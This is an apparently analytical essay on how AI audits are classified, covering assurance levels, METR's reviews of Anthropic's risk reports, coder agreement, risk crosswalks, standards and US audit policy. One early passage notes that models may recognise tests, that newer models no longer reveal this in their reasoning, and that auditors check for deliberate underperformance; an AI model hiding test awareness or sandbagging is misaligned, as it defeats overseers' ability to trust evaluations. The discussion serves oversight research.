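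METR had much deeper access for its November review of the August report's section on the risk of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early-warning threshold. The threshold gave METR a more specific claim to judge than "the risk is low". The two reviews covered different questions, so we can't tell from them how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions.

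Doubt remained even with more access. In the assessment it published alongside this review, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about it. The IAASB defines assurance by the confidence of a report's users, so a redaction can reduce assurance without changing the auditor's confidence.

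Assurance also applies only to a particular version of a claim. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, because Anthropic planned to change the report. METR promised to update the review again if the final changes materially affected its opinions.

The AALs have a more basic limitation for questions about misalignment, because they mainly measure protection against error and deception by the company, and a model could mislead an honest company. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised who was questioning them, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. AAL-2 auditors would look for models that deliberately underperform,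 and AAL-3 auditors would study the models' inner workings. Unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques could still remain at AAL-3, according to Brundage and colleagues, and inspecting a company's chips would not reveal them.

### Ranking audits with different targets

Gender Shades would not reach even AAL-1, because its researchers had only public access. METR's October review comes closer to AAL-1, but the gaps by gender and skin tone that Gender Shades found are much better established than METR's best guess. The AALs were never meant for studies like Gender Shades, and using them as a general ranking would place it below a review whose conclusion is less certain.

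How confident an auditor can be depends on the claim, and broad claims are harder to support than narrow ones. Suppose a company has ten AI systems and an auditor is 95% confident that each one is safe. If their faults are independent, the auditor can be only about 60% confident that all ten are safe (0.95¹⁰). Both figures come from the same evidence, so it would be misleading to say that the conclusion about one system comes from a better audit.

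One audit clearly gives more assurance than another if it supports the same claim with more confidence, or a stronger claim with at least as much confidence. A claim is stronger than another if it implies the other. For example, "all ten systems are safe" is stronger than "the chatbot is safe" if the chatbot is one of the ten. Neither "the chatbot is safe" nor "the hiring tool treats women and men equally" implies the other, so audits of these two claims have no natural order.

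Accountants can use a short scale because they check nearly the same claim about every set of accounts, namely that it follows known rules. The AALs have a similar advantage as long as people use them only for frontier developers and the same categories of risk. Even then, a higher level isn't always worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues point out that requiring the same level everywhere would make audits either too weak where the stakes are highest or too burdensome where a lighter check would be enough.

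For other AI audits, a classification could record the claim, the criterion and the auditor's confidence separately. METR's October review would then have two entries, one for the level of risk and one for the strength of Anthropic's argument.

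## How the categories overlap when real audits are sorted

Authors usually illustrate a classification with audits that fit it. A harder test is to sort a few well-known audits by every classification.

The table sorts six audits: Gender Shades; a study that compared pairs of TikTok accounts; a bias audit of a hiring tool under New York City's Local Law 144; the child-welfare workshops; a yearly audit of a platform under the EU's Digital Services Act; and METR's October 2026 review (by Jurkovic and colleagues) of Anthropic's risk report. "Two" means an audit fits more than one value, and "None" means no value fits. The table uses the five designs from 2014 for data collection, and "technical or social" refers only to the evidence.

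| Division | Gender Shades | TikTok accounts | Local Law 144 | Child-welfare workshops | Digital Services Act | METR's October review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | None: photographs sent to an API | Sock puppet | None: applicants' records | Noninvasive user audit, roughly | Two or more: auditor chooses | None: a document |
| Target | Product | Product | Two: tool or whole hiring decision | Ecosystem | Two: company and service | Two: company and models |
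| Timing | After launch | After launch | Two: before or after | None: no single launch | After launch | After launch |
| Technical or social | Technical | Technical | Technical | Social | Two: both | Two: both |
| Process, output or outcome | Output | Output | Two: output or outcome | None: people's views | Two: process and output | Two: process and output |
| Baseline | Two: technical and ethical | None: no standard | None: no pass mark | None: no standard | Legal | None: no agreed standard |
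| Party | Two: see below | Third-party | Two: second or third | None: no single company | Two: second or third | Two: second or third |
| Access | Black-box | Black-box | Outside-the-box | None: no system examined | Two: documents and tests | Outside-the-box |
| Assurance | None stated | None stated | None: no conclusion | None stated | Formal opinion | None: a best guess |

Only 22 of the 54 cells have a single value. Someone else might fill in several cells differently, but probably not enough to give most cells a single value.

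The TikTok study fits best, with a single value in seven of its nine cells. This is unsurprising, since the 2014 designs were meant for outsiders studying internet platforms. The workshops fit much less well. Classifying an audit by timing, party and access requires a single system with a launch date and an owner, but the researchers talked to people about algorithms in child welfare generally. The choice between black-box and white-box access therefore doesn't apply, and the right entry would be "not applicable" even with a better definition of "black-box".

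The Digital Services Act audit has the opposite problem. Six of its cells have two or more values and none is empty, because the auditor examines both a company and its service and can use both documents and tests. The simplest solution is to split the audit into parts and classify each one. A reader could often do this from the published report, since the auditor must describe the elements examined and the methods used, according to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024).

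Some cells are empty only because a list of categories is too short. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), a guide to auditing platforms under the Digital Services Act, adds a "document audit" for material such as terms of service and transparency reports, which would fit METR's review. Other cells have two values because a rule allows either. For example, a Local Law 144 audit can use pooled data from several employers, so it can come before one company starts using a tool and after another has started.

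Gender Shades is listed under two party categories because Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it, worked at Microsoft Research when it was published. The study was independent of IBM and Face++ but not fully independent of Microsoft, whose software it also tested.

### Three kinds of overlap

Many overlaps are harmless because the divisions are independent. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI projects for sustainability, describes its method as external, *ex post* and broadly ethics-based, with elements of empirical and technical audits. "External" and "*ex post*" can both apply because one describes the auditor and the other the timing.

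An auditor's party also doesn't determine its access, since METR had much deeper access to Anthropic for its November review than for its October one. Even auditors with identical access can differ in data and computing power, as in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues.

Audits are hard to sort when a single list mixes categories from independent ways of dividing them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists six "targets" for auditing: functional, operational, human-AI interaction, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale impact. Compliance describes how something relates to a rule, whereas human-AI interaction is something an auditor can examine. A Local Law 144 audit could go under both, because the law requires it and recruiters often act on the tool's scores. *Auditing Recommender Systems* at least acknowledges that its own list mixes types based on the information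 analysed with types based on how the auditor collects it.

Another kind of overlap occurs when two ways of classifying audits are distinct but correlated. In the survey by Birhane and colleagues, 22 of the 273 abstracts about products, data or ecosystems mention qualitative methods. Six of the 15 ecosystem abstracts do, compared with the one or so we would expect if method were unrelated to target (15 × 22 / 273 ≈ 1.2).

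Nine of the 15 abstracts on ecosystem audits mention no qualitative methods, so it would be a mistake to define these audits by such methods. Knowing an audit's target helps a reader guess its method, but a classification has to record both because the guess is sometimes wrong.

The third kind of overlap comes from using one word for different things. "Third-party" is the most troublesome example, but "empirical" is also used inconsistently. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy defines every algorithm audit as an empirical study, which makes the phrase "empirical AI audits" redundant. Verma and colleagues use that phrase for one particular kind of audit, which they consider close to adversarial auditing. Other names are confusing even when they have only one meaning. Urman and colleagues renamed Bandy's "carrier puppet" method "repurposing" because researchers repurpose a platform's own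 functions and use no puppet.

If people still disagree once they know the facts, their dispute is probably about words. For example, people can agree that a platform hires its Digital Services Act auditor and gives it inside access, yet disagree about whether the auditor is a third party, and more research on the audit would not settle that. By contrast, whether ecosystem auditors usually rely on interviews is a factual question that a larger survey could answer.

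### How many combinations there are

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Take five divisions:

- five ways to collect data
- four targets (dataset, model or product, organisation, ecosystem)
- two kinds of method (technical, social)
- three levels (process, output, outcome)
- three parties (first, second, third)

These give 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations. Adding four types of access and three time periods would raise the total to 4,320.

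Most of the 360 possible combinations must be empty in any existing collection of audits. Bandy's 62 studies would fill only 17% of them even if no two studies had the same combination. The 176 studies that Urman and colleagues reviewed could fill at most 49%, and probably fill far fewer, since 87 of them used the same method and all of them examined platforms open to the public.

Some combinations are empty because they make no sense. A sock puppet imitates a user, so it can't be used to audit a dataset, which has no users. Ruling out that pair removes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. Other combinations are possible but rare. For example, a company could run sock puppets against its own product, but its staff would usually have easier ways to get the data.

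The distinction matters to anyone who uses a taxonomy to look for gaps in research. Counting empty combinations would make the field look almost entirely unexplored, even though many of the gaps are ones nobody could or should fill. Each of the 17 labels can be useful even if most combinations never occur, so empty combinations don't mean that the divisions are bad.

### Whether two people would agree

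Whatever the number of categories, they are of little use if people apply them differently. Suppose two people, called coders, separately sort 100 studies as technical or social:

| | Second coder: technical | Second coder: social | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: technical | 73 | 12 | 85 |
| First coder: social | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 73 + 8 = 81 studies, or 81%. The agreement expected by chance and Cohen's kappa are:

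pₑ = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

κ = (0.81 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.34

That is low, and the table shows where the coders disagreed. Of the 27 studies that at least one coder called social, both coders called only eight social. Their lists of social audits would therefore be quite different.

Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common each category is. If the coders had agreed on 41 technical and 40 social studies, and their 19 disagreements had run almost equally in both directions, agreement would still be 81%, but kappa would be about 0.62. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* had this problem when two people coded 200 turns of conversation using twelve categories. Kappa was at least 0.65 for all but the two rarest. Tests of an audit taxonomy should therefore include enough social audits, even if most published audits are technical, and report the full table as well as kappa.

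The sample also has to be large enough to estimate kappa precisely. With 100 studies, a kappa of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6.

Ordinary kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious. That is suitable for unordered categories such as sock puppets and scraping, but not for assurance levels, where confusing the lowest level with the highest is worse than confusing two neighbours. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for ordered categories, for more than two coders and for missing data. It compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ expected by chance:

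α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Few published figures show how well coders agree when they apply audit taxonomies. Bandy coded the audit methods without a second coder and tested agreement only on the type of problem (discrimination, distortion, exploitation or misjudgement). On 12 randomly chosen studies, Bandy and a second coder had a kappa of 0.42. After discussing their disagreements and revising the scheme, they agreed perfectly on 12 other studies (kappa of 1.0).

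The improvement is encouraging, but 12 studies is a small sample. Two coders who disagree about 22% of studies would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The second coder had also discussed the difficult cases with Bandy, so someone with only the written definitions might agree less often.

Urman and colleagues' two coders agreed on the method in 96% of cases and the type of problem in 90%, but on the language of the content in only 80%. Language was harder to code because many studies covered several languages without listing them.

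The reviewers for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* agreed 82% of the time on whether the first 50 documents belonged in the review, but this figure does not measure agreement on which kind of audit each document described. No published agreement figures were found for sorting audits by party, access or level, or as technical or social, though these are some of the most disputed divisions.

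Some qualitative researchers would object to testing categories by whether coders agree. In reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's interpretation is part of the method, so agreement isn't the right measure of quality. That is reasonable for a study of what auditing means to people. But when a regulator writes "third-party audit" into a rule, companies and auditors have to know what counts as one, so the category shouldn't depend on who reads it.

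### An existing table with several divisions

Hartmann and colleagues made one of the fuller attempts to combine divisions. They argue that EU law should give researchers and civil society more access to AI systems, and they use a table of audit types to show what such outsiders contribute. The table compares the types by auditor, scope, independence, professional standing and timing. These are its main features in simplified form:

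| Type | Party | Scope | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk or impact assessment | First or second | Broad: risks of using the system | Before deployment |
| Ethics-based internal audit | First or second | Narrow: specific harms | Before deployment |
| Conformity assessment | First or second | Broad: compliance | Before deployment, with later monitoring possible |
| Research or civil society audit | Third | Narrow: specific harms | After deployment |
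| Regulatory inspection | Third | Broad: compliance | Before or after, possibly ongoing |
| Impact evaluation or sociotechnical audit | Third | Effects on users or the population | After deployment |

The table works well for the three academic studies among the six cases. Hartmann and colleagues give Gender Shades as an example of a research audit, and the TikTok study also belongs in that category. The child-welfare workshops fit fairly well in the last row, which lists affected communities as possible auditors.

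It works less well for audits that companies pay for or allow on agreed terms. A Local Law 144 audit has a narrow scope and usually a hired auditor, like an ethics-based internal audit, but most Local Law 144 audits use data from tools that are already deployed. METR's October review resembles a risk assessment, except that it covered models already running. A Digital Services Act auditor checks compliance every year under contract, which is closest to a conformity assessment, but conformity assessments take place mainly before deployment.

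These problems have the same cause. Company insiders often examine systems before launch, and outsiders often have to wait until afterwards, so party and timing tend to go together. The table builds this tendency into its description of each type, which leaves little room for a hired auditor who examines a system in use. Hartmann and colleagues do mention first- and second-party audits after deployment in their introduction.

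They also use "third-party" in two ways. They define a third-party auditor as an independent organisation with no contract with the developer, but describe Digital Services Act auditors, whom the platforms hire, as independent third parties. The text also lists five types of audit, while the table includes a sixth, the ethics-based internal audit.

The line between narrow and broad audits is also hard to draw, as Hartmann and colleagues admit. They class tests for bias as narrow and impact evaluations as broad, but a review of impact evaluations that they cite includes work on reducing bias.

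They don't claim that the table is complete or fully adequate, and they say that a systematic comparison was not the purpose of their paper. The table is a useful guide to what each type of audit usually looks like. But if it were treated as a set of rules, the annual audit that EU law requires of every very large platform would not fit properly under any type.

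## Attempts at one shared taxonomy

Hartmann and colleagues built their table to support an argument about EU law. People who want a scheme everyone can use have tried four approaches: a simple map, a table linking existing lists, an official vocabulary, and a definition in a law or agreement.

### A map with few dimensions

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the US civil liberties nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), starts with the purpose of an assessment. An assessment can inform people about a system's features and risks, evaluate whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, communicate the results to those who need them, or change how someone behaves.

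Goals matter because the same name can cover work with different aims. Red-teaming, for example, means trying to make an AI system misbehave. A company needs a wide range of testers who can use the system freely if it wants to discover harms nobody foresaw, but it may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol if it wants to check a known safeguard. A company that asks for "red-teaming" without stating a goal may recruit the wrong people.

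Bogen then places each assessment on two scales. One is the scope of the inquiry, which runs from broad to narrow:

| Scope | What the assessor asks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | What harms might there be? | Interviews with communities that a system may affect |
| Structured | Which harms on an agreed list occur? | A human rights impact assessment |
| Focused | How does this one harm arise, and how serious is it? | A study of a system's effect on elections |
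| Specific | What is the value of this metric, or does the system meet this requirement? | The calculation of an impact ratio |

The other scale rates independence from low to high, based on how much the company controls which systems the assessor sees, what the assessor can ask and how much becomes public.

The child-welfare workshops were exploratory and highly independent, since no vendor controlled the questions. A Local Law 144 audit is specific, and its independence is medium at best because the employer or vendor usually hires the auditor. The map shows why neither could replace the other, since the workshops looked for unknown harms and the audit measures a known one. It also shows that the name "bias audit" is misleading, because Bogen lists bias audits as focused work, which looks at a harm from several sides, but the one New York City requires is a specific calculation.

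Two very different audits can still fall at the same point on the map, because it doesn't record an audit's target, data source, timing or access. Gender Shades and ProPublica's study of reoffending scores were both specific and highly independent, but Gender Shades sent photographs to commercial products, while ProPublica compared old predictions with public records of what defendants did next.

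Bogen's scale includes access indirectly, as its description of low independence begins with an assessor's direct and privileged access to an organisation. This is a problem because METR had that kind of access to Anthropic for its November review, yet kept control of its conclusions. The scale also leaves out who pays.

The goals are harder to separate than the scopes. Bogen's main list puts public pressure on companies under "change", but the list of goals that suit exploratory work puts it under "communicate". Most audits also have several goals. The map is therefore more useful for planning an audit than for classifying one afterwards. For example, a legislator can use it to see that exploratory interviews alone won't provide evidence for enforcement, and that a metric won't find unknown harms.

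### A crosswalk between lists of risks

A crosswalk records which entries in existing schemes correspond, without changing the schemes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* does this for AI risks, for which at least 74 taxonomies exist. It links its own list of risks to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. Linking those 18 frameworks directly to one another would take 153 tables (18 × 17 / 2), but linking each to a central list takes 18.

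The central list has 70 risks in ten categories. Each risk has a permanent identifier, and Eticas publishes part of the list in formats that software can read. One entry covers leaks of personally identifiable information (PII), as when a chatbot reveals someone's email address. It maps to seven of the frameworks:

| Framework | Corresponding entry | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | A control: prevent PII leakage | Exact |
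| MIT's AI Risk Repository | Privacy leaks | Exact |
| AIR 2024, a list of risks from regulations and company policies | A clause on PII | Exact |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Personal information in a model's output | Exact |
| Generative AI guidance from NIST, the US standards agency | Data privacy | Close |
| A data privacy vocabulary from W3C, the web standards body | Unauthorised disclosure of data | Close |
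| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Attacks on confidentiality | Narrow |

The last column prevents some mistakes. For example, the AI Act's clause covers only part of the risk, so an auditor who tested only for leaks under attack would have evidence for that clause but none about leaks during ordinary use.

Even an exact match can mislead. Eticas publishes its list in SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies. In SKOS, if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. A program could therefore treat the AIUC-1 and IBM entries as interchangeable. But the AIUC-1 entry is an instruction to prevent leaks, which a company can comply with, while IBM's only describes a risk.

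The paper's worked example shows why agreeing on a list of risks doesn't mean agreeing on how to test for them. It uses published results from a public benchmark on an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and measured how often the model revealed them. It never did when the prompt contained no examples of a model giving away an address. It revealed addresses 51% of the time when the prompt contained one such example, and 84% of the time when it contained three.

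Eticas grades by the worst result, so it gives the model the highest severity, 5 out of 5, and the lowest grade, E. An auditor who used the same model, test and name for the risk but averaged the three results would get 45%, below the 60% at which the highest severity begins.

The threshold also depends on how the leak happens. If a model reveals personal data from its training material, the highest severity begins at 30%, because the person using the model may not know the data is there. Eticas has named a third kind of leak, between customers of the same service, but has not yet designed a test for it.

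The paper argues that naming a risk is the easy part of auditing and that most taxonomies do only that. But Eticas, which sells audits, publishes its thresholds only for worked examples and keeps the rest private. Two auditors could therefore use the same public identifier and still produce grades that aren't comparable.

The ten categories also mix different kinds of things. "Bias and Fairness" refers to a kind of harm, "Agentic AI" to a kind of technology, and "Organisational Readiness" to a condition of the company. Their definitions change between versions too. Version 3 broadened PII leakage and renamed it "sensitive information leakage", so an audit report has to record which version the auditor used.

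Within these limits, a company that has to satisfy several frameworks can use the crosswalk to find out which of them concern the same risk. The crosswalk doesn't cover who conducted an audit, what access they had or how confident they were.

### Standard vocabularies

ISO/IEC 17000 is an international vocabulary for conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets specified requirements. It applies to toys and laboratories as well as software. An assessor first selects what to examine, then gathers evidence by testing, inspection or auditing. Someone reviews the evidence, decides whether the requirements are met and issues a statement. Further checks may follow. In this vocabulary, an audit is one way of gathering evidence within a longer process.

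The name of the statement depends on who issues it. A supplier makes a declaration about its own product, and an independent body issues a certification. Accreditation is a statement that an assessor is competent and impartial. For example, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for the certifiers that check companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

The standard also defines the three parties, but the field scan *Who Audits the Auditors?* defines them differently. In the standard, the first party supplies the thing being assessed. The second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. An assessor can take a fee from the supplier and still be a third party, as certifiers routinely do.

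A certifier hired by a vendor is therefore a third party under ISO/IEC 17000 but a second party under the field scan. A hospital that tests a chatbot before buying it is a typical second party under the standard, but the field scan reserves that term for contractors. The standard's definitions suit certification better because certifiers already use them. They are less helpful to someone worried that the fee will influence the auditor.

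The vocabulary works only when someone has specified requirements. Sweeney's study and the child-welfare workshops had none, so there was nothing to certify.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses a wider term, AI assurance, for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are. Developers can do this work themselves. DSIT's earlier guide, *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), lists six techniques: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property). The list is a practical introduction, but its categories overlap. For example, a Local Law 144 audit could count as a bias audit because of its subject and as a compliance audit because employers need it to comply with the law.

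DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to help buyers recognise good assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying methods such as a particular kind of bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. DSIT decided to start with professionals. It judged the market too immature for the other two, partly because technical standards for AI are still developing and firms often combine methods to suit each client.

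DSIT also warned that certifying methods now could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and that a certificate is hard to update as practice improves. The warning also applies to an official taxonomy of audits, because a government category can make an unsettled practice look settled. Certification can involve repeated testing, however. US accountants now offer an established examination of a company's controls combined with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of AI agents every three months.

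DSIT's roadmap describes access as a range from white-box access down to minimal access, which means access to relevant documents. If this vocabulary became standard, it would lose information, because access to documents and access to a model can't be ranked on one scale.

In June 2026 the UK launched an AI Assurance Consortium to continue this work. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its tasks, including a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assurance providers need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes these as building blocks for a future certification scheme for professionals. It also calls auditing the most mature area.

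The UK may therefore classify auditors before it classifies audits. Research for DSIT found that people who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge. A skills framework that reflects this difference would give some official standing to the division between process-oriented and technology-oriented audits.

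### Definitions in law and agreements

US politicians have begun to write outside assessment into policy before anyone has settled the vocabulary. Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors for advanced models.

The proposals differ in what they would create. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes five forms: independent audits of certain uses of AI, a market of private organisations that certify models, a single independent or semi-independent testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside teams embedded in AI companies. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, uses "third-party assessment" for any work by outsiders to assess, evaluate, audit or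 verify AI. That definition suits a survey of proposals but is too broad for a legal duty.

Four of the 2026 measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Who assesses | What they assess | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | An independent third party, every year | Frontier models | State requirement |
| California S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405 | Independent third parties that meet new standards | AI systems and models | Bills, as of June 2026 |
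| Federal testing before release | A government centre | Frontier models | Voluntary framework |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Whether a company's safety controls work | Voluntary pledge |

According to ML Strategies, a government relations firm, the Illinois law is the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. California's approach concerns the assessors. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that legislators Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan agreed to amend their bills so that together the bills would set standards for independent assessments.

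At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order directed agencies to create a framework for the secure deployment of frontier models. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, will test these models before deployment. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a government tester might not be a third party if the government plans to use the model.

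The accord is the loosest of the four. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Six companies signed it in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Two companies could both say they had kept the same promise even if one hired consultants to read its policies for two weeks and the other gave a team of researchers months of access to its models.

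The deadlines add another problem. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it had written its own standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helped to write them, it would later be judging its own work, which is one of the conflicts that Desai describes.

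More precise definitions are possible. New York City's rules for Local Law 144 exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a significant financial interest in either. A 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements was also precise about the criterion. As Bogen explains, it required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to check its advertising system against metrics in the settlement. Meta could not change those metrics on its own.

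That precision came from a narrow dispute about one system. Illinois's law has to cover every frontier model within its scope, including those with abilities nobody has tested yet. Fixed metrics would be easier to enforce there too, but they would soon miss important risks.

### Would one scheme help?

A company can now advertise an "independent audit" with little risk, because almost any outside review fits somebody's definition. If customers and regulators shared a definition, they could show when such a claim was false. An honest company would also benefit, because buyers could tell its expensive audit from a rival's cheap one.

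A shared scheme would also save work. Bogen reports that AI practitioners told researchers they waste a lot of time deciding which topics deserve attention when they lack established taxonomies. Academics have a similar problem, because Bandy's categories only roughly match those of Urman and colleagues.

Common categories would not guarantee comparable results, because a taxonomy can at most provide agreement on which question an audit should answer. Upstart, a US lending company, and the outside monitor of its lending model both wanted to know whether a less discriminatory model could be equally accurate. They reached an impasse over method, mainly over how to allow for statistical uncertainty.

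One argument against a single scheme is that audits have different purposes. Bogen concludes that no single scope or degree of independence can serve every goal. Data & Society similarly opposes relying on a single laboratory checkpoint for models designated as "frontier", and calls for several approaches to oversight along the whole chain of development and use. A good shared taxonomy would have room for every approach, so neither point rules one out. But both count against a ranking that treats one kind of audit as the standard and the others as inferior.

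Another argument against a shared taxonomy is that categories go out of date. The 2014 list of data-collection methods has no place for the EU's moderation database, and a list of access types from 2025 would already need an entry for embedded assessors. This objection is stronger against fixed lists of audit types than against facets, because a question such as "What could the auditor see?" has remained useful while the possible answers have changed.

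The best-supported argument is that official schemes favour what is easy to measure. Auditors produce ratios under Local Law 144 because the law requires them, and CDT thinks the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Bogen warns that a company can focus on improving a metric while neglecting the cause of the problem, until the metric no longer means much. Companies can also cite an established taxonomy to justify not looking for risks outside it. Even popular measures may be poor ones. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

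Even a taxonomy that includes exploratory work could have this effect, because a regulator can check a number more easily than an interview. The main defence is to keep describing audits separate from deciding which ones are mandatory. A classification that anyone can use to describe a workshop or a benchmark does less harm than a list of approved methods.

### A common record, tried on an invented audit

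One compromise would let people keep their own labels but ask every auditor to publish a short record with one entry for each facet. Some of the record's contents already have support. Bogen wants auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined, and to set the range of acceptable results before they test. Desai wants reports to specify what the assessor examined and excluded.

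Suppose a company sells software that scores applicants for rented flats. A housing association that uses the software chooses a small firm to audit it, and the company hires and pays the firm. The auditors compare the scores of 2,000 past applicants. They also interview 12 disabled people whose applications the association rejected.

A record with one entry per facet fails immediately, because the two parts of the audit need different answers. It works better with one column per finding:

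| Entry | Comparison of scores | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Version 3.2 of the scoring model, with the association's pass mark | The whole application process |
| Question | Do households with a disabled member pass often enough? | What problems did disabled applicants have? |
| Criterion | At least 0.8 times the rate of other households, set before the test | None |
| Timing | Eight months after launch | Nine months after launch |
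| Evidence | 2,000 past scores | 12 interviews |
| Level | Output | Outcome, as applicants described it |
| Access | Scores and documents, but no queries to the model | Names of rejected applicants |
| Who chose the auditor | The association | The association |
| Who paid | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who set the scope | The association | The auditor |
| Who controls publication | The association, but the vendor can remove trade secrets | The association |
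| Finding | A ratio of 0.84 | Five people could not explain on the form that they had missed rent while in hospital |
| Confidence | 95% interval: 0.74 to 0.95 | The problem exists, but its frequency is unknown |
| Not covered | Staff's final decisions | People who gave up before applying |

The ratio comes from 168 passes among 400 households with a disabled member (42%) and 800 among 1,600 other households (50%). The standard error of its logarithm is:

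√((1 − 0.42)/168 + (1 − 0.50)/800) ≈ 0.064

The 95% interval runs from 0.84 × e^(−1.96 × 0.064) to 0.84 × e^(1.96 × 0.064), or about 0.74 to 0.95. The result meets the criterion, but a true ratio below 0.8 would also be consistent with the data. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool had passed an independent bias audit. Anyone who read the record would see that the pass was uncertain, that the vendor paid for the audit, and that applicants had a problem with the form that the scores could not show.

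Readers can also translate the record into other schemes. On CDT's map, the comparison of scores is specific and the interviews are exploratory. Under the field scan's definition, the firm is a second-party auditor because the vendor hired it. Under ISO/IEC 17000, it is a third party if it is independent of the vendor and does not act for the association, which has an interest as a user. Readers can't reconstruct the record from these labels, since knowing only that an audit was "second-party" doesn't tell them who chose the auditor or who controlled the report.

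Existing schemes could supply some of the entries. An auditor could name a risk by its Eticas identifier and version number, or quote the section of a law that sets the criterion. If the auditor's field has assurance levels, the level could go in the confidence row.

Answers could be chosen from fixed options or written as free text. Fixed options would let software search thousands of records, but they would go out of date and might push auditors towards whatever was on the list. Free text would allow for new kinds of audit, but two people might describe the same audit differently. A reasonable design would fix the questions, offer common answers and always allow a written one. Its designers would then test how often two people recording the same audit gave the same answers.

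The record also depends on the auditor's honesty and the company's permission. An auditor could choose a criterion to fit the result and then claim to have set it beforehand, unless someone had registered it in advance. A company could refuse to let the auditor disclose the access terms. The record should then show that the company withheld them, because a blank could also mean that the auditor forgot to enter them.
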